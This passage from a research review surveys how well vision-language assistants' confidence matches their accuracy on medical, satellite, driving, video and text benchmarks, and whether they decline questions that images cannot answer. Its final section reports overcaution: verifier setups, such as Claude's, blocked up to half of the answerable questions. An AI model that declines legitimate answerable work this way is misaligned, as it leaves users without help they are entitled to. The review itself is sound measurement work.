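| InternVL3-8B | 61.8 | 0.81 | 20.4 | 0.73 |
| InternVL3-38B | 54.9 | 0.77 | 23.1 | 0.71 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-7B | 43.4 | 0.64 | 21.3 | 0.67 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-34B | 47.2 | 0.75 | 28.5 | 0.63 |

Average confidence exceeded accuracy by 19 to 34 points. The gap was wider on free answers than on yes-or-no questions (40 points versus 21 for Qwen3-VL-8B). A small language model marked the free answers, sometimes too strictly. An expert who checked 125 of its verdicts found 19 acceptable answers marked wrong and 6 unacceptable ones marked right. Those 125 came from a sample of 500 and included every case on which three judges disagreed, so marking errors probably added only a few points to the gap overall.

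Larger models were no better calibrated. From the smallest Qwen3-VL to the largest, accuracy and confidence both rose by 9 points. In all three families, AUROC fell as the models grew. A likely reason is that larger models give the same answer more consistently, whether it is right or wrong. On yes-or-no questions, Qwen3-VL-32B had an average confidence of 0.99 but an accuracy of 78%. Its AUROC was 0.52, barely better than guessing.

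All eight are open models with at most 38 billion parameters, and their results may not carry over to leading proprietary models. When Xuan and colleagues tested stated confidence in 2025, most assistants were overconfident, but OpenAI's o3 was well calibrated on every task in the study. Newer models have since replaced o3, and its result doesn't show how well calibrated they would be on X-rays.

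Byun's team also tried six ways of asking models to state their confidence, including asking for reasoning first, warning that confident mistakes would be punished, and asking for three guesses with probabilities. Only asking for three guesses helped with any consistency, and the improvement was small. For the models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, it lowered the average ECE on free answers from 41.9 points to 35.6.

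### Correcting the medical assistants

Platt scaling did far better than any prompt. It passes the confidence c through a logistic curve with two fitted numbers, a and d:

corrected confidence = 1 / [1 + exp(−(a × c + d))]

After being fitted on labelled medical questions, the method cut the average ECE of stated confidence from 41.9 to 4.2 points on free-form answers and from 24.3 to 3.8 points on yes-or-no questions. Unlike the reinforcement learning that other teams have tried, it doesn't require retraining the assistant.

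However, the curve doesn't change how the answers rank by confidence, so AUROC stays the same. For InternVL3-8B's stated confidence on yes-or-no questions, AUROC is 0.52 before and after the correction. Even if the corrected confidence has a low ECE, a doctor could not use it to decide which answers to check.

Hallucination-aware calibration, the correction that Byun and colleagues propose, adds a second signal h that can change the order:

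corrected confidence = 1 / [1 + exp(−(a × c + b × h + d))]

To compute h, the method samples ten answers to the original image and ten to a slightly altered copy, groups them by meaning, contrasts the two sets and takes the entropy of the result. A high h suggests that the assistant is not relying on the image. The fitted b was never positive, so a high h never raises confidence. The correction raised AUROC by an average of 0.053 across the eight assistants, and by 0.073 on free answers. Its calibration error was about the same as with Platt scaling. The table gives AUROC on free answers for three of the assistants.

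| Assistant | Stated confidence | Stated, corrected | Sampled confidence | Sampled, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 0.71 | 0.77 | 0.64 | 0.75 |
| InternVL3-8B | 0.61 | 0.74 | 0.76 | 0.79 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-7B | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.71 | 0.73 |

The largest gains are for stated confidence, but they are less impressive given that the signal h takes 20 extra answers per question. For InternVL3-8B and LLaVA-NeXT-7B, plain sampled confidence from 20 answers gives an AUROC at least as good as corrected stated confidence. The case for the method is clearest for Qwen3-VL-8B.

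On yes-or-no questions, h helped inconsistently. Replacing h with the difference between the model's internal scores for "yes" and "no" raised Qwen3-VL-8B's AUROC by a further 0.15, but a service that returns only text doesn't provide those scores.

As few as 10 to 25 labelled examples give most of the correction's benefit, and going beyond 100 to 200 adds little. Settings fitted on one of the three datasets also worked fairly well on the others, but all three contain similar kinds of radiology questions. Contrastive models tuned on one set of medical images became much worse calibrated on others.

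### Satellite and driving images

Assistants can be very well calibrated on unusual images after training on enough similar questions. *EarthJev* (Benfenati, Rinaldi and Tommasino, 2026) fine-tuned five models on 70,890 questions about land cover in satellite images, such as which quadrant of the picture contains most of the farmland. The models answered 86% to 90% of 36,028 test questions correctly, with an ECE of only 0.5 to 0.6 points.

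Two of the five models, Qwen3-VL-2B and InternVL3-2B, are also in the medical study, where their untuned versions had ECEs of 31.6 and 22.7 points. On satellite images, ordinary fine-tuning was enough for near-perfect calibration. The comparison is loose because the satellite study used token-probability confidence and gave the models a fixed set of answers.

The test used the same five question types and the same image collection as the training. Benfenati and colleagues also tried other researchers' questions about images in that collection, including kinds that the training never covered, such as counting and seasons. Accuracy dropped to about 60% on yes-or-no questions and, for four of the five models, to about 40% on questions with four options. They report only accuracy for these questions, so it is unknown whether the models became overconfident. They may have, because CoOp left CLIP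 well calibrated on the classes used in tuning but badly overconfident on new ones. Calibration in other regions and seasons is also untested. In medicine, Byun and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Du and colleagues in which fine-tuning on radiology data raised accuracy but often worsened calibration.

For driving, *Towards Reliable Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (2026) scores assistants on accuracy, ECE and the Brier score. It computes AUROC from a separate uncertainty score that accounts for how much the important parts of the image contribute to the answer, so a good AUROC would not show that the assistant's ordinary confidence distinguishes its correct answers from its mistakes.

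### News photographs and "I don't know"

Chen, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Unveiling Uncertainty*, built an out-of-distribution test from news that was newer than the assistants. They collected 6,774 press photographs from July 2024 and used GPT-3.5 to write 20,968 four-option questions from the accompanying articles, such as who recently held a farewell reception at an embassy. The photographs look like any other press photographs, so the assistants are unfamiliar only with the events.

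Chen and colleagues assumed that no assistant could know the answers and counted how often each one abstained. LLaVA-1.5, an open assistant from 2023, never abstained in either its 7-billion or 13-billion-parameter version. When the prompt invited them to say they didn't know, the smaller version abstained on 57% of the questions and the larger on 24%. (The paper gives 42.8% for the smaller version, but its counts show that this is the share of questions the model answered.) On a sample of 1,000 questions, the same change to the prompt raised GPT-4o's abstention rate from 6% to 70% and Claude 3 Haiku's from 13% to 68%.

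These figures do not measure calibration, because the test did not record confidence. An assistant that guesses among four options with a confidence of 0.25 is perfectly calibrated if a quarter of its guesses are right. Some questions also allow a good guess, such as one that asks whom President Biden backed for the 2024 election and includes Kamala Harris among the options.

The "I don't know" dataset sorts existing questions by whether a particular assistant can answer them. The assistant answers each question ten times, and the question counts as known only if all ten answers are right. Under this strict rule, a question that the assistant has a 90% chance of getting right each time has only a 35% chance of counting as known, even though the assistant could reasonably answer it with high confidence.

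The results on PathVQA, a set of questions about pathology images, are the most relevant to specialised domains. When invited to abstain, the smaller LLaVA declined 59% of the questions it did not know, but also 48% of those it did. The larger version distinguished the two better, declining 51% and 30% respectively. Chen and colleagues report that the invitation raised the smaller model's "truthful" score, the share of questions it either knew and answered or did not know and declined, from 7% to 58%. However, declining every question would have scored 93%, because the model knew so few of the answers.

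### How far should confidence fall?

*OODBench* (Lin, Bai and colleagues, 2026) measured accuracy on roughly 40,000 yes-or-no questions about whether an image contains a given kind of object. The images come from COCO and LVIS, which show everyday scenes, and from two driving datasets, nuScenes and Cityscapes.

Two image-text models, CLIP and BLIP-2, select the difficult cases. Each model scores how well an image matches the name of an object in it, and flags the pair if the score is below 0.05 or another name scores higher. Pairs that only one model flags form the simpler set, and pairs that both flag form the harder one. People then check a sample. The method tends to select objects that are incidental to the scene or have an unusual form, so a traffic cone at the edge of a street view might be selected.

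GPT-4o got 92.0% right on ordinary pairs, 73.4% on the simpler set and 65.1% on the harder one. Every object appears in two questions with opposite answers, so guessing gives 50%. An assistant that recognised 30% of the cases and guessed the rest would also get about 65%.

Lin and colleagues did not measure confidence, so their benchmark does not show whether GPT-4o's confidence falls along with its accuracy. If its average confidence matched its 92% accuracy on ordinary pairs and stayed there on the harder set, its ECE on that set would be at least 27 points. If its average confidence fell to 65%, matching its accuracy on the harder set, the ECE could be close to zero.

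### Hard or unfamiliar?

A domain can be difficult for a model without being new to it, and developers rarely publish enough about their training data to show whether it is new. The three medical datasets had been public for years before Qwen3-VL was released, so its developers may have trained on them. Benfenati and colleagues face the same problem, because the training data for EarthDial, one of their models, include the satellite collection they used for testing.

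Large overconfidence also occurs on ordinary pictures, as Erol found with Qwen2.5-VL-7B. Qwen3-VL-2B was about as accurate on the medical questions as Qwen2.5-VL-7B was on general ones, and its average confidence was lower, at 0.86 compared with 0.999. The two studies used different models and confidence signals, but their results don't suggest that assistants are more overconfident on questions about medical images than on equally hard questions about everyday ones.

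Chen and colleagues compare the same two assistants, both from 2023, across several benchmarks. The table shows the assistants' token-probability confidence on random subsets of those benchmarks.

| Questions about | LLaVA-1.5-7B accuracy (%) | LLaVA-1.5-7B ECE | Qwen-VL-Chat accuracy (%) | Qwen-VL-Chat ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General images (MMBench) | 74.1 | 7.5 | 76.2 | 7.9 |
| Film screenshots | 79.0 | 6.1 | 78.8 | 6.2 |
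| Living things and their habits | 77.0 | 9.2 | 74.0 | 15.8 |
| Mathematical diagrams | 21.5 | 20.2 | 31.4 | 14.6 |

Film screenshots caused no extra miscalibration. Both models were poorly calibrated on mathematical diagrams, but these were also by far the hardest questions, so the cause could be the type of image or the difficulty. Difficulty alone doesn't explain miscalibration, since Qwen-VL-Chat had its highest ECE on living things, where it was right 74% of the time.

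Lin and colleagues argue that OODBench is unfamiliar to models as well as hard. They examined 50 open models whose training data are documented and include COCO. They used the same method to pick out difficult pairs of photographs and objects from COCO's training set, then checked whether the models' training text mentioned the object in that photograph. For 49 of the 50 models, they put the share of pairs with such a mention at no more than 5%. The models had therefore seldom learned to name that object in that photograph, though they had learned from many other pictures of the same kinds of object. The training data for GPT-4o and Gemini are secret, so Lin and colleagues rely on accuracy having fallen about as much for these models as for the open ones. The same drop would also occur if the questions were merely hard.

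OODBench also compares its images with COCO images that were hard for an object detector, YOLOv8. Across nine assistants, accuracy fell by 6 to 33 points on the detector's hard images and by a more uniform 12 to 28 points on the harder OODBench set. Only 4% of that set's COCO pairs were among the detector's hard cases. The more uniform drop may only reflect the use of CLIP and BLIP-2 to select the images. Several of the assistants use image encoders trained in the same way as CLIP, so images that are hard for CLIP are likely to be hard for all of them. Selecting images with two other image-text models instead changed the accuracy of four assistants by at most 2.2 points, but those models also learned by matching images with text and may have the same weakness.

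The right remedy depends on the cause. If an assistant fails on scans because it has seen too few, more training on scans should raise its accuracy. If the scan is ambiguous even to a specialist, accuracy can't rise much, so confidence has to come down. Platt scaling can lower average confidence in either case, because it needs only labelled examples that show how often the assistant is right.

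## Is confidence about images worse than confidence about text?

Language models are often overconfident on plain text too, so overconfidence on a blurred photograph or an X-ray is not necessarily caused by the image. A fair comparison gives a model the same problem in both forms. Xuan and colleagues did this in May 2025 with IsoBench, a benchmark that has an image version and a text version of each problem. A function appears as a plotted curve or a formula, a network as a drawing or a table of connections, and a chess position as a picture of the board or the list of moves that led to it. Science questions come with either a diagram or a written description. They tested 14 models, which reasoned step by step and then stated a confidence from 0% to 100%. The table shows ECE, in points, for seven of them.

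| Assistant | Accuracy, image (%) | Accuracy, text (%) | ECE, image | ECE, text | AUROC, image | AUROC, text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 75.2 | 85.9 | 21.6 | 13.1 | 0.57 | 0.77 |
| o1 | 69.0 | 87.2 | 26.5 | 10.9 | 0.67 | 0.88 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 53.7 | 78.2 | 43.1 | 20.0 | 0.55 | 0.73 |
| InternVL3-78B | 54.1 | 76.8 | 41.2 | 19.8 | 0.55 | 0.80 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 49.2 | 44.2 | 38.9 | 47.0 | 0.50 | 0.56 |
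| o4-mini | 78.1 | 88.8 | 11.0 | 5.8 | 0.74 | 0.84 |
| o3 | 79.5 | 89.7 | 3.7 | 8.1 | 0.75 | 0.93 |

ECE was higher on images than on text for 12 of the 14 models, all except Qwen2-VL-7B and o3. The gap also appeared with a different prompt. When GPT-4.1 had to give three guesses with probabilities, its ECE was 19.9 points on images and 10.6 on text.

### Lower accuracy or worse confidence?

Nearly all the assistants were also less accurate on images, which by itself raises ECE if stated confidence barely changes. Suppose an assistant's stated confidence is always 97%. If it answers 86% of text questions and 75% of image questions correctly, its ECE is 11 points on text and 22 on images. These figures are close to GPT-4.1's. Given its accuracy and ECE, GPT-4.1's average confidence can be at most 97% on images and 99% on text.

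The same explanation fits the other models. For all 12 assistants with a higher ECE on images, accuracy fell by more than ECE rose. Qwen2-VL-7B, which was more accurate on images, was also better calibrated on them.

A low ECE on text may only mean that the questions were easy. Qwen2.5-VL-72B got 99.1% of the mathematics problems right as text and 60.3% as images, with ECEs of 0.8 and 35.3 points. It was nearly certain of its answers in both forms, which matched its accuracy only on the text versions. On chess, which was hard in both forms, GPT-4.1 was almost as overconfident with text as with images. It got 51.0% right from the list of moves, with an ECE of 46.0 points, and 45.4% right from the picture, with an ECE of 52.0.

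The higher ECE on images is still a problem for users, because an answer with 97% confidence is less likely to be right when the question is given as an image. But the cause seems to be that confidence doesn't change with the difficulty of the question, which affects text as well.

AUROC was lower on images than on text for 13 of the 14 assistants. This looks like stronger evidence that confidence is worse on images, since a fall in accuracy does not automatically lower AUROC, but much of the gap may come from pooling four subjects. For GPT-4.1, the four subjects' separate AUROCs average 0.61 on both images and text. Its mistakes on text were mostly in chess, where its confidence was slightly lower, so the pooled AUROC partly measures whether confidence separates chess from algebra. Within chess alone, 11 of the 14 assistants still had a lower AUROC on images. GPT-4.1's fell only from 0.75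 on text to 0.69 on images, but InternVL3-78B's fell from 0.77 to 0.54.

### Why o3 is an exception

The higher ECE of o3 on text comes mainly from underconfidence. It solved 99.3% of the mathematics problems from text, with an ECE of 7.5 points. Its average confidence could exceed that accuracy by at most 0.7 points, so its confidence must have been too low, averaging about 92%. It was also underconfident in science and algorithms, where it got 98% right.

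Its pooled ECE of 3.7 points on images also understates its miscalibration in most subjects, because overconfidence in some cancelled out underconfidence in others. The separate ECEs were 8.8 points for mathematics, 16.2 for chess, 9.4 for science and 3.4 for algorithms.

Xuan and colleagues attribute o3's good calibration to its ability to use images within its reasoning. That may be part of the reason, but o3 was unusually cautious on text too, which suggests a more general effect of its training. The other model with this ability, o4-mini, had the usual gap. OpenAI has not published enough about either model's training to settle the question.

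The team also tested the assistants on factual questions that come in a text-only version and a version with an image. With the image, ECE rose for 9 of 13 assistants, including GPT-4.1 (from 15.3 points to 27.5), but fell for o3 (from 11.7 to 8.5). Qwen2.5-VL-7B's ECE fell from 38.1 points to 25.2 even though its accuracy dropped by 13 points. This ECE covers only attempted questions, so the model either became less confident or declined more of the questions it would have got wrong.

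### Printing the question inside the image

Another test, MMMU-Pro, contains difficult questions about images from many academic subjects. In its standard form, the model reads the question and options as text. In the "vision" form, it receives a single image containing the question, the options and the original picture. The standard form comes with either four or ten options, which provides a useful comparison.

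| Assistant | Accuracy, 4 options (%) | Accuracy, 10 options (%) | Accuracy, 10 printed in the image (%) | ECE, 4 options | ECE, 10 options | ECE, 10 printed in the image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 73.4 | 65.0 | 59.5 | 23.1 | 32.1 | 37.3 |
| o1 | 77.7 | 70.4 | 64.4 | 17.4 | 24.5 | 30.3 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 64.4 | 53.8 | 49.7 | 28.0 | 39.2 | 43.1 |
| o3 | 80.4 | 73.7 | 67.6 | 6.0 | 4.7 | 7.7 |

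Printing the question in the image raised ECE for all 14 assistants, which Xuan and colleagues see as a sign that vision and language are poorly aligned. But for GPT-4.1, o1 and Qwen2.5-VL-72B, adding six wrong options as ordinary text raised ECE more. In both cases, ECE rose by about as much as accuracy fell. When the question moved into the image, AUROC changed by less than 0.04 for every assistant, so confidence separated right from wrong answers about as well as before. Reading the question from the image makes the task harder, and most assistants do not lower their confidence to match.

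### Does learning to see spoil calibration on plain text?

Developers usually build a vision-language assistant by adding an image encoder to an existing language model and training the two together. This training changes the language model's parameters, so it could also worsen calibration on questions without an image.

In 2024, Chen and colleagues found little sign that vision-language assistants are worse calibrated on text than the language models underneath them. They compared four assistants from 2023 with their language models on five multiple-choice text tests, using token-probability confidence. The assistant had the lower ECE in 13 of the 20 comparisons, but some of the increases in the others were large. On elementary science questions, LLaVA-1.5-13B had an ECE of 17.7 points, compared with 6.4 for its language model, Vicuna-13B.

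*Bridging the Missing-Modality Gap* (Kim, Choi and colleagues, May 2026) reported severe damage in one of the same pairs, LLaVA-1.5-7B and Vicuna-7B. The tests also overlap. MMLU covers academic and professional subjects, and ARC covers school science.

| Test | Vicuna accuracy (%) | LLaVA accuracy (%) | Vicuna ECE | LLaVA ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU, Chen and colleagues | 37.5 | 42.1 | 21.3 | 22.4 |
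| ARC, Chen and colleagues | 70.0 | 78.5 | 3.3 | 2.2 |
| MMLU and ARC combined, Kim and colleagues | 53.9 | 39.8 | 20.1 | 42.0 |

The two teams' results differ on accuracy as well as calibration. In the 2024 results, LLaVA was more accurate than Vicuna on both tests. In the 2026 results, it was 14 points less accurate, and its score on the combined test was lower than its earlier score on either test alone. Differences in the prompt or in how the researchers extracted answers could explain this, but neither paper gives enough detail to tell. The lower accuracy could account for about two thirds of the 22-point gap in ECE. The gap shrinks to 5 points when confidence is measured by how much sampled answers differ in meaning, and to 7 points when it is measured by the difference in probability between the top two answers.

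Kim and colleagues also tested a newer pair of models. On text, Qwen2.5-VL-7B had an ECE of 7.8 points, compared with 3.4 for Qwen2.5-7B. The difference is much smaller than for the older pair, and image training may not be the cause. Qwen2.5-VL-7B had been through instruction tuning, which teaches a model to follow requests, while Qwen2.5-7B had not. Earlier work that Chen and colleagues cite found that instruction tuning alone makes language models overconfident.

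In another experiment, Kim and colleagues replaced the photographs in 4,500 visual questions with written descriptions. LLaVA's accuracy fell from 88.3% to 72.3% and its ECE rose from 8.8 points to 25.4, so here the text version had the worse calibration. ECE again rose by about as much as accuracy fell. When the image generator Stable Diffusion drew a new picture from each description, accuracy recovered to 84.4% and ECE fell to 14.9 points. Kim and colleagues infer that LLaVA needs some visual input to work properly, not only the facts in the picture. However, an image generator also fills in typical details that a description leaves out, and these may help LLaVA guess common answers.

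### Filling the place of a missing image

Their repair, the Latent Imagination Module, gives the assistant made-up image vectors when there is no image:

1. The module starts with one learned vector for each patch of the image that the assistant would normally receive.
2. Several layers adjust these vectors according to the words of the question.
3. The results go where the image vectors would go, and the assistant answers as usual.

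Kim and colleagues kept the assistant's parameters fixed and trained only the module to make the right answer more probable, using 2,000 labelled questions from MMLU and ARC. They didn't train it to reproduce the vectors of real images, because many different pictures can fit the same words.

On MMLU and ARC, LLaVA's accuracy rose from 39.8% to 62.2% and its ECE fell from 42.0 points to 3.7. Temperature scaling with 500 labelled questions lowered ECE only to 9.5 points. On eight text tests that the module had not seen, average accuracy rose from 48.8% to 66.0% and ECE fell from 38.4 points to 12.5.

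These large gains may have little to do with imagining a picture. The module was trained on the right answers to multiple-choice questions, so it may simply have helped LLaVA handle that format. On a test of whether two sentences mean the same thing, LLaVA's accuracy went from 34% to 66%, as it would if LLaVA had switched from always giving one of the two answers to always giving the other. The results on 2,017 illustrated science questions also suggest that the gains don't come from imagined pictures. With every illustration removed, LLaVA plus the module got 56.8% right with an ECE of 9.4 points, while LLaVA alone with the real illustrations got 54.5% right with an ECE of 30.5. Vectors made from the question alone can't contain what the illustration showed, so something else must explain the improvement over the real images.

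Kim and colleagues tried filling the gap with zeros, random vectors, repeated spaces and blank pictures. None of these gave similar gains, so the choice of filler matters. But none had been trained on the 2,000 questions, and a trained filler with no connection to images might work just as well.

### Results from 2026 that break a simple rule

Video gives a more extreme example of confidence that doesn't change with the form of the question. In *Not Another Text Benchmark*, Chakraborty, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked assistants what happens before or after a given action in a video, with four options shown as either short descriptions or clips. Gemini 2.5 Pro got 73.9% right with text options but only 30.0% with clips, where chance is 25%. The team measured confidence by the perplexity of the probabilities over the options, which is 1 if one option has all the probability and 4 if all four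 are equally likely. Gemini's perplexity was low and almost the same in both versions. Qwen2.5-VL-72B was less confident overall, and even less so with clips.

Chakraborty and colleagues describe Gemini as overconfident with both kinds of option. But if its confidence was the same with both and its accuracy was 44 points lower with clips, it must have been far more overconfident with clips. Much of the drop in accuracy may reflect a harder question. One of the wrong clips was the right clip played backwards, a distinction no text option required, and people got only 44% right with clips.

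The opposite pattern appears in a model trained on text, images and video together. *UniJev* (Wang, Jian and colleagues, October 2026) trained this 2-billion-parameter model to assign probabilities to a supplied list of answers without generating text. Its average confidence was 5.4 points below its accuracy on images but 1.8 points above it on text. About half of its answers on images had a confidence between 0.90 and 0.95, and nearly all of those were right. Of the few text answers with a confidence above 0.95, only 70% were right. Using a single temperature for both would therefore improve calibration on one and worsen it on the other.

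The model is underconfident on images partly because of how the team trained it. The training target gave the right answer a probability of 0.9 instead of 1, which discourages confidence above 0.9 even when the model is always right. A version trained with a target of 1 was only 1.5 points underconfident on images. Among the versions with 9 billion parameters, the one trained with a target of 1 was overconfident on text, images and video, while the one trained with 0.9 was underconfident on all three.

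Wang and colleagues also tested five general-purpose assistants, using token-probability confidence.

| Assistant | Accuracy, text (%) | Accuracy, image (%) | ECE, text | ECE, image | ECE, video |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-2B | 66.1 | 68.7 | 10.5 | 5.8 | 5.0 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 76.8 | 76.7 | 6.0 | 4.3 | 3.1 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 84.7 | 78.9 | 2.8 | 2.7 | 7.5 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 76.4 | 83.0 | 13.2 | 5.3 | 8.4 |
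| Gemma 4 26B | 82.7 | 84.6 | 16.4 | 12.4 | 30.8 |

None of the five models was worse calibrated on images than on text, and their confidence also separated right from wrong answers better on images, with AUROCs of 0.90 to 0.94 compared with 0.67 to 0.83. These results show that ECE is not always higher on images, but they don't show that images improve calibration, because the image and text questions were different. Qwen3.8-27B was 6 points less accurate on the images than on the text, but its average confidence also fell by 6 points, from 0.84 to 0.78. Most of the assistants in the 2025 study did not adjust their confidence in this way, although that study used stated confidence rather than token probabilities.

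### Which models have figures for images?

Text and image tests often cover different models. *Confidence Bench* (ffrench-Constant, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 commercial models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google in July 2026. Its 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions cover spatial reasoning, precise calculation, the exact wording of well-known books, and facts a model could hardly know, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a certain day. Each model answered and stated a probability in three separate runs.

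Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the best Brier scores, both 0.103, with ECEs of 6.9 and 8.6 points. A volunteer with internet access and one minute per question scored 0.105. Five models scored worse than 0.1875, the expected score for random guessing with a stated confidence of 25%. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite was the worst, at 0.367 with an ECE of 34.4 points, so recent models are not always well calibrated. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which was so confident about video clips, had an ECE of 19.8 points on these text questions.

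The models accept images, but the benchmark contains only text, and ffrench-Constant and colleagues leave multimodal tests to future work. The table compares the benchmark's coverage with that of the other studies.

| Study | Models | Confidence signal | What it compares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xuan and colleagues | 14 commercial and open assistants from 2024 and 2025 | Stated | The same problems as images and as text |
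| Chen and colleagues | Four open assistants from 2023 | Token probability | Assistants and their language models on text |
| Kim and colleagues | LLaVA-1.5-7B, with a check on Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Mainly token probability | Assistants and their language models on text; images and descriptions |
| Chakraborty and colleagues | Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen2.5-VL-72B | Perplexity over the options | Text options and video clips |
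| Wang and colleagues | Five open general-purpose assistants, plus specialised models | Token probability | Different questions in text, images and video |
| ffrench-Constant and colleagues | 15 commercial models from 2025 and 2026 | Stated | Text only |

The October 2026 figures include image results for recent open assistants such as Qwen3.8-27B and Gemma 4, but not for commercial ones. Kang and colleagues tested Gemini 3.1 Pro on images, but asked it only for low, medium or high confidence. Good calibration on text is weak evidence that these commercial models are well calibrated on images. In the 2025 comparison, o1 had an ECE of 0.7 points on mathematics problems presented as text and 18.7 on the same problems presented as images.

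## Do assistants decline questions that the image cannot answer?

Suppose a right answer scores 1, a wrong answer −3 and abstaining 0. If an assistant has a probability p of being right, its expected score from answering is:

p × 1 + (1 − p) × (−3) = 4p − 3

If a correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses 3, and abstaining scores 0, answering has a positive expected score only when the probability of being correct is above 75%. The assistant should therefore answer when its confidence is above that threshold and otherwise abstain. If a wrong answer loses c points, the threshold is c / (c + 1), or 90% when c is 9.

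The rule works only if confidence is calibrated. With a threshold of 75%, the model in the earlier ECE example gives only the 60 of its 100 answers that have confidence 0.9, and 45 of those are right. If 90% of them were right, as that confidence implies, the model would average 0.6 points per answer, or 36 in total. Instead it gains 45 points for its right answers and loses 45 for the 15 wrong ones, so it scores zero, the same as if it had never answered.

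Coverage is the share of questions a system answers, and risk is the share of those answers that are wrong. In the example, the threshold lowers coverage from 100% to 60% and risk from 29% to 25%. *Reliable Visual Question Answering* (Whitehead, Petryk and colleagues, 2022) applied this trade-off to questions about images. *When Visual Evidence Is Insufficient* (Suresh, Dayal and colleagues, 2026) describes selective visual question answering as a task in which a system abstains when its expected risk is high.

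When a picture does not contain the answer to a question, any definite answer deserves low confidence. VizWiz (Gurari, Li and colleagues, 2018) contains real examples, because blind people took its photographs and could not check whether they showed what the question was about. *From Knowing to Abstaining* (He and Chen, 2026) used VizWiz for training and counted a question as unanswerable only if at least seven of ten annotators had said it was. Annotators sometimes disagree about whether a picture answers a question, so the label is partly a matter of judgement.

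### Three ways to spoil a multiple-choice question

Miyai, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Unsolvable Problem Detection*, built MM-UPD by introducing three faults into questions from an existing multiple-choice test:

- **Missing option.** They removed the correct option from 820 questions.
- **Options that do not fit.** They gave 919 questions the options of some other question, so that a question about a colour might offer a list of cities.
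- **Question that does not fit the image.** They paired 356 questions with the wrong picture.

An assistant that always abstains would score 100% on unanswerable questions, so MM-UPD pairs each one with an ordinary version. The assistant gets credit only if it answers the ordinary version correctly and declines the unanswerable one, so always answering and always abstaining both score zero.

The table shows results for the missing-option fault. The first column gives accuracy on the ordinary questions, which is roughly the highest paired score an assistant could reach. The other columns give the paired score with no hint, with "None of the above" as an extra option, and with an instruction to choose that answer if every option is wrong. Newer models have replaced all four assistants.

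| Assistant | Ordinary questions (%) | Paired, no hint (%) | Paired, extra option (%) | Paired, instruction (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 74.4 | 0.6 | 38.8 | 37.1 |
| CogVLM-17B | 71.5 | 0.5 | 39.3 | 3.8 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-34B | 84.3 | 53.2 | 29.9 | 55.2 |
| GPT-4V | 80.0 | 49.0 | 50.5 | 56.1 |

LLaVA-1.5 almost never declined without a hint, but it declined more often when given an extra answer option. The same option lowered LLaVA-NeXT-34B's score because the model seldom chose it. The instruction made CogVLM answer "None of the above" to most of the ordinary questions too, which a score on faulty questions alone would not have shown.

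### Questions that people and models wrote to be unanswerable

UNK-VQA, by Guo, Jiao and colleagues (2024), starts from ordinary questions about COCO photographs and alters either the image or the question. According to He and Chen, its five kinds of change are swapping in a misleading image, masking an object, copying or moving an object, adding details to the question that the image does not support, and removing details that the question needs.

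For *MoHoBench*, Zhu, Duan and colleagues (2025) left the images unchanged and had four assistants write new questions about them. The 12,158 questions fall into four types. For a photograph of elephants by the water, the assistants might ask why the elephants gathered there (missing context), how they cope with the blizzard (a false premise), whether the scene evokes the interconnectedness of living beings (a subjective question), or what "the thing" is doing (a vague description).

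On average, 28 assistants declined 21.3% of the questions that the image could not answer. Llama-3.2-90B declined the most, at 55.3%, and QVQ-72B the fewest, at 7.4%. Both models are large, so size does not explain the difference. The average is low partly because Zhu and colleagues kept only questions that at least three of five strong assistants had tried to answer, and then tested several of those same assistants.

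Most assistants declined fewer than 5% of the subjective questions, the largest of the four groups. It is debatable whether they should have declined more, since someone who asks what a scene evokes may well want an opinion. MoHoBench contains no answerable questions, so an assistant that declines every question would get a perfect refusal rate.

In a further test of five assistants on 1,000 of the questions, adding noise to the pictures generally made the assistants decline less often. Lowering the contrast made some decline more often and others less often. Degrading a picture therefore doesn't reliably make an assistant more cautious, even when the question was already unanswerable.

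### Absent, degraded and contradictory evidence

*Knowing When Not to Answer* (Madhusudhan, Yadav and Lacoste, April 2026) tested newer assistants on MM-AQA, a benchmark of 553 science and engineering questions about pictures and 1,526 questions about long documents. Slightly fewer than half the questions in each part are unanswerable because the researchers removed, damaged or contradicted the evidence needed to answer them.

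They compared a standard prompt, which lets the assistant abstain, with a strong one that states the consequences of a wrong answer. They also built two multi-agent systems. In the sequential system, one copy of the assistant proposes an answer, and a second copy, the verifier, approves it or replaces it with "I don't know". In the iterative system, the verifier can also ask for a revision, for up to three rounds.

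The table gives results for the picture questions. The third column shows the share of answerable questions that each system declined, calculated from the reported totals.

| System | Answerable, right (%) | Answerable, declined (%) | Unanswerable, declined (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, standard prompt | 60.7 | 0 | 1.2 |
| GPT-5, standard prompt | 68.3 | 1 | 4.9 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B, standard prompt | 50.0 | 1 | 4.0 |
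| Claude Sonnet 4.5, strong prompt | 59.7 | 5 | 41.7 |
| GPT-5, strong prompt | 61.8 | 11 | 37.2 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B, strong prompt | 47.3 | 2 | 18.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, sequential, standard prompt | 38.2 | 50 | 82.9 |
| GPT-5, sequential, standard prompt | 53.6 | 22 | 61.7 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B, sequential, standard prompt | 36.0 | 29 | 56.2 |

Under the standard prompt, all three assistants answered at least 95% of the unanswerable questions about pictures. The strong prompt helped considerably with little downside, especially on documents, where Claude Sonnet 4.5 declined 71% of the unanswerable questions, up from 17%. The verifier caught even more unanswerable questions, but Claude's verifier also blocked half of the answerable ones. Extra rounds of revision did not consistently improve the results.

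An assistant's stated confidence can help identify unanswerable questions that it would otherwise try to answer. Madhusudhan and colleagues asked for a confidence rating from 1 to 5 and counted any answer rated 3 or lower as an abstention. With the standard prompt, GPT-5 then declined 59% of unanswerable document questions, up from 2%, while its accuracy on answerable ones fell only from 62.9% to 61.7%. They chose the cut-off using the same questions, so the gain may be somewhat smaller on others.

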